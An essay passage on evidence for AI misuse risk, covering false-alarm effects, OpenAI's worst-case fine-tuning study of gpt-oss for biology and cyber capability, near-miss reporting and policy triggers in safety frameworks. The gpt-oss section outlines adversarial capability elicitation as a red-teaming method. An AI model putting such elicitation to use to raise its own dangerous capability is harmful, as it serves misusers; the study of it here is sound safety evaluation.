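Acting early also has a drawback that the expected-cost example leaves out. People who hear repeated warnings about harms that don't happen may ignore a later warning that is right. Research on tornadoes provides good evidence of this. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

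Tornado warnings are frequent, and residents soon find out whether they were right. Warnings about AI are rarer and vaguer, so the effect of false alarms may be larger or smaller. That effect is still a reason not to justify every precaution by predicting a disaster.

Developers can instead say what they don't know. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes this statement and also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who said current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A quiet year doesn't make Anthropic's statement a false alarm, because Anthropic had not predicted an attack.

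Krueger's remark is right if "show" means "prove", but a good test that finds no danger is still some evidence of safety. A developer who can never rule out danger also has a credibility problem, because a warning that applies to every new model does little to help people decide which ones to worry about.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a misuser could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made versions of the larger model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them. They assumed a skilled misuser who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

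Overall, even these versions did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

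Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might offer slightly more biological capability than other open-weight models, but did not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The researchers had tried to make gpt-oss more dangerous but had not done the same with the competing models, so they may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

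The study compared gpt-oss both with other open-weight models and with a fixed level of risk. The fixed level partly answers the objection about rising baselines, because a model above "High" would be unacceptable even if a competitor had already released a dangerous one. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as a substitute for real misuse. Somebody may also find a better way to use gpt-oss years after its release, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it.

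A worst-case test, like the laboratory trials with novices, gives results without anyone waiting for misuse. But only the trials can show whether people manage to use the information a model can provide.

### Near misses and triggers

Pilots in the United States have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, even when nobody was hurt. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so investigators can learn from them much sooner. A similar system for AI could collect failed attacks, suspicious DNA orders and serious attempts at misuse that a developer blocked.

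Suppose a danger would lead to one successful attack every ten years, with 50 serious but unsuccessful attempts for each success. If observers hear of one failed attempt in five, they should get about one report a year. Two years without a successful attack would be 82 percent likely, and so only weak evidence against the danger, while two years without a report of a failed attempt would be only 14 percent likely. Such reports would also help with the preparedness paradox by showing what the precautions had stopped.

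Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. Companies may hesitate to admit that someone nearly misused their model, so a reporting system would probably need to protect them from embarrassment or punishment. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret at first, because it could reflect more attempts or more companies taking part.

Developers and governments can also decide in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. At least 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these contain such commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes thresholds at which a company may pause the release or further development of a model until it has sufficient safeguards. Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public is an example of a strong response to a dangerous capability. But Zhang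 notes that how well such frameworks work in practice is largely untested, and that companies might not keep to them under pressure.

A policy trigger should be something people can observe before a disaster. For example, a government could decide now to require worst-case tests of open-weight models if a laboratory trial gives a result that forecasters have already said would alarm them, such as 25 percent of novices succeeding with AI compared with 5 percent without it.

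Triggers should also lift precautions, or the precautions will outlast the reasons for them. A government might promise to lift a restriction after two quiet years if it has checked that observers would notice at least half of all incidents. Even if every misuser had started immediately, the rule of three would give an upper bound of three incidents a year. That might be low enough to lift a restriction meant to prevent small frauds, but not one meant to prevent attacks on power grids.

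Hosted models usually reach a capability some months before open-weight ones, so a government could use hosted models' test results to trigger rules about open-weight releases. It would have to pass the law beforehand, since a few months is not enough time to write one.
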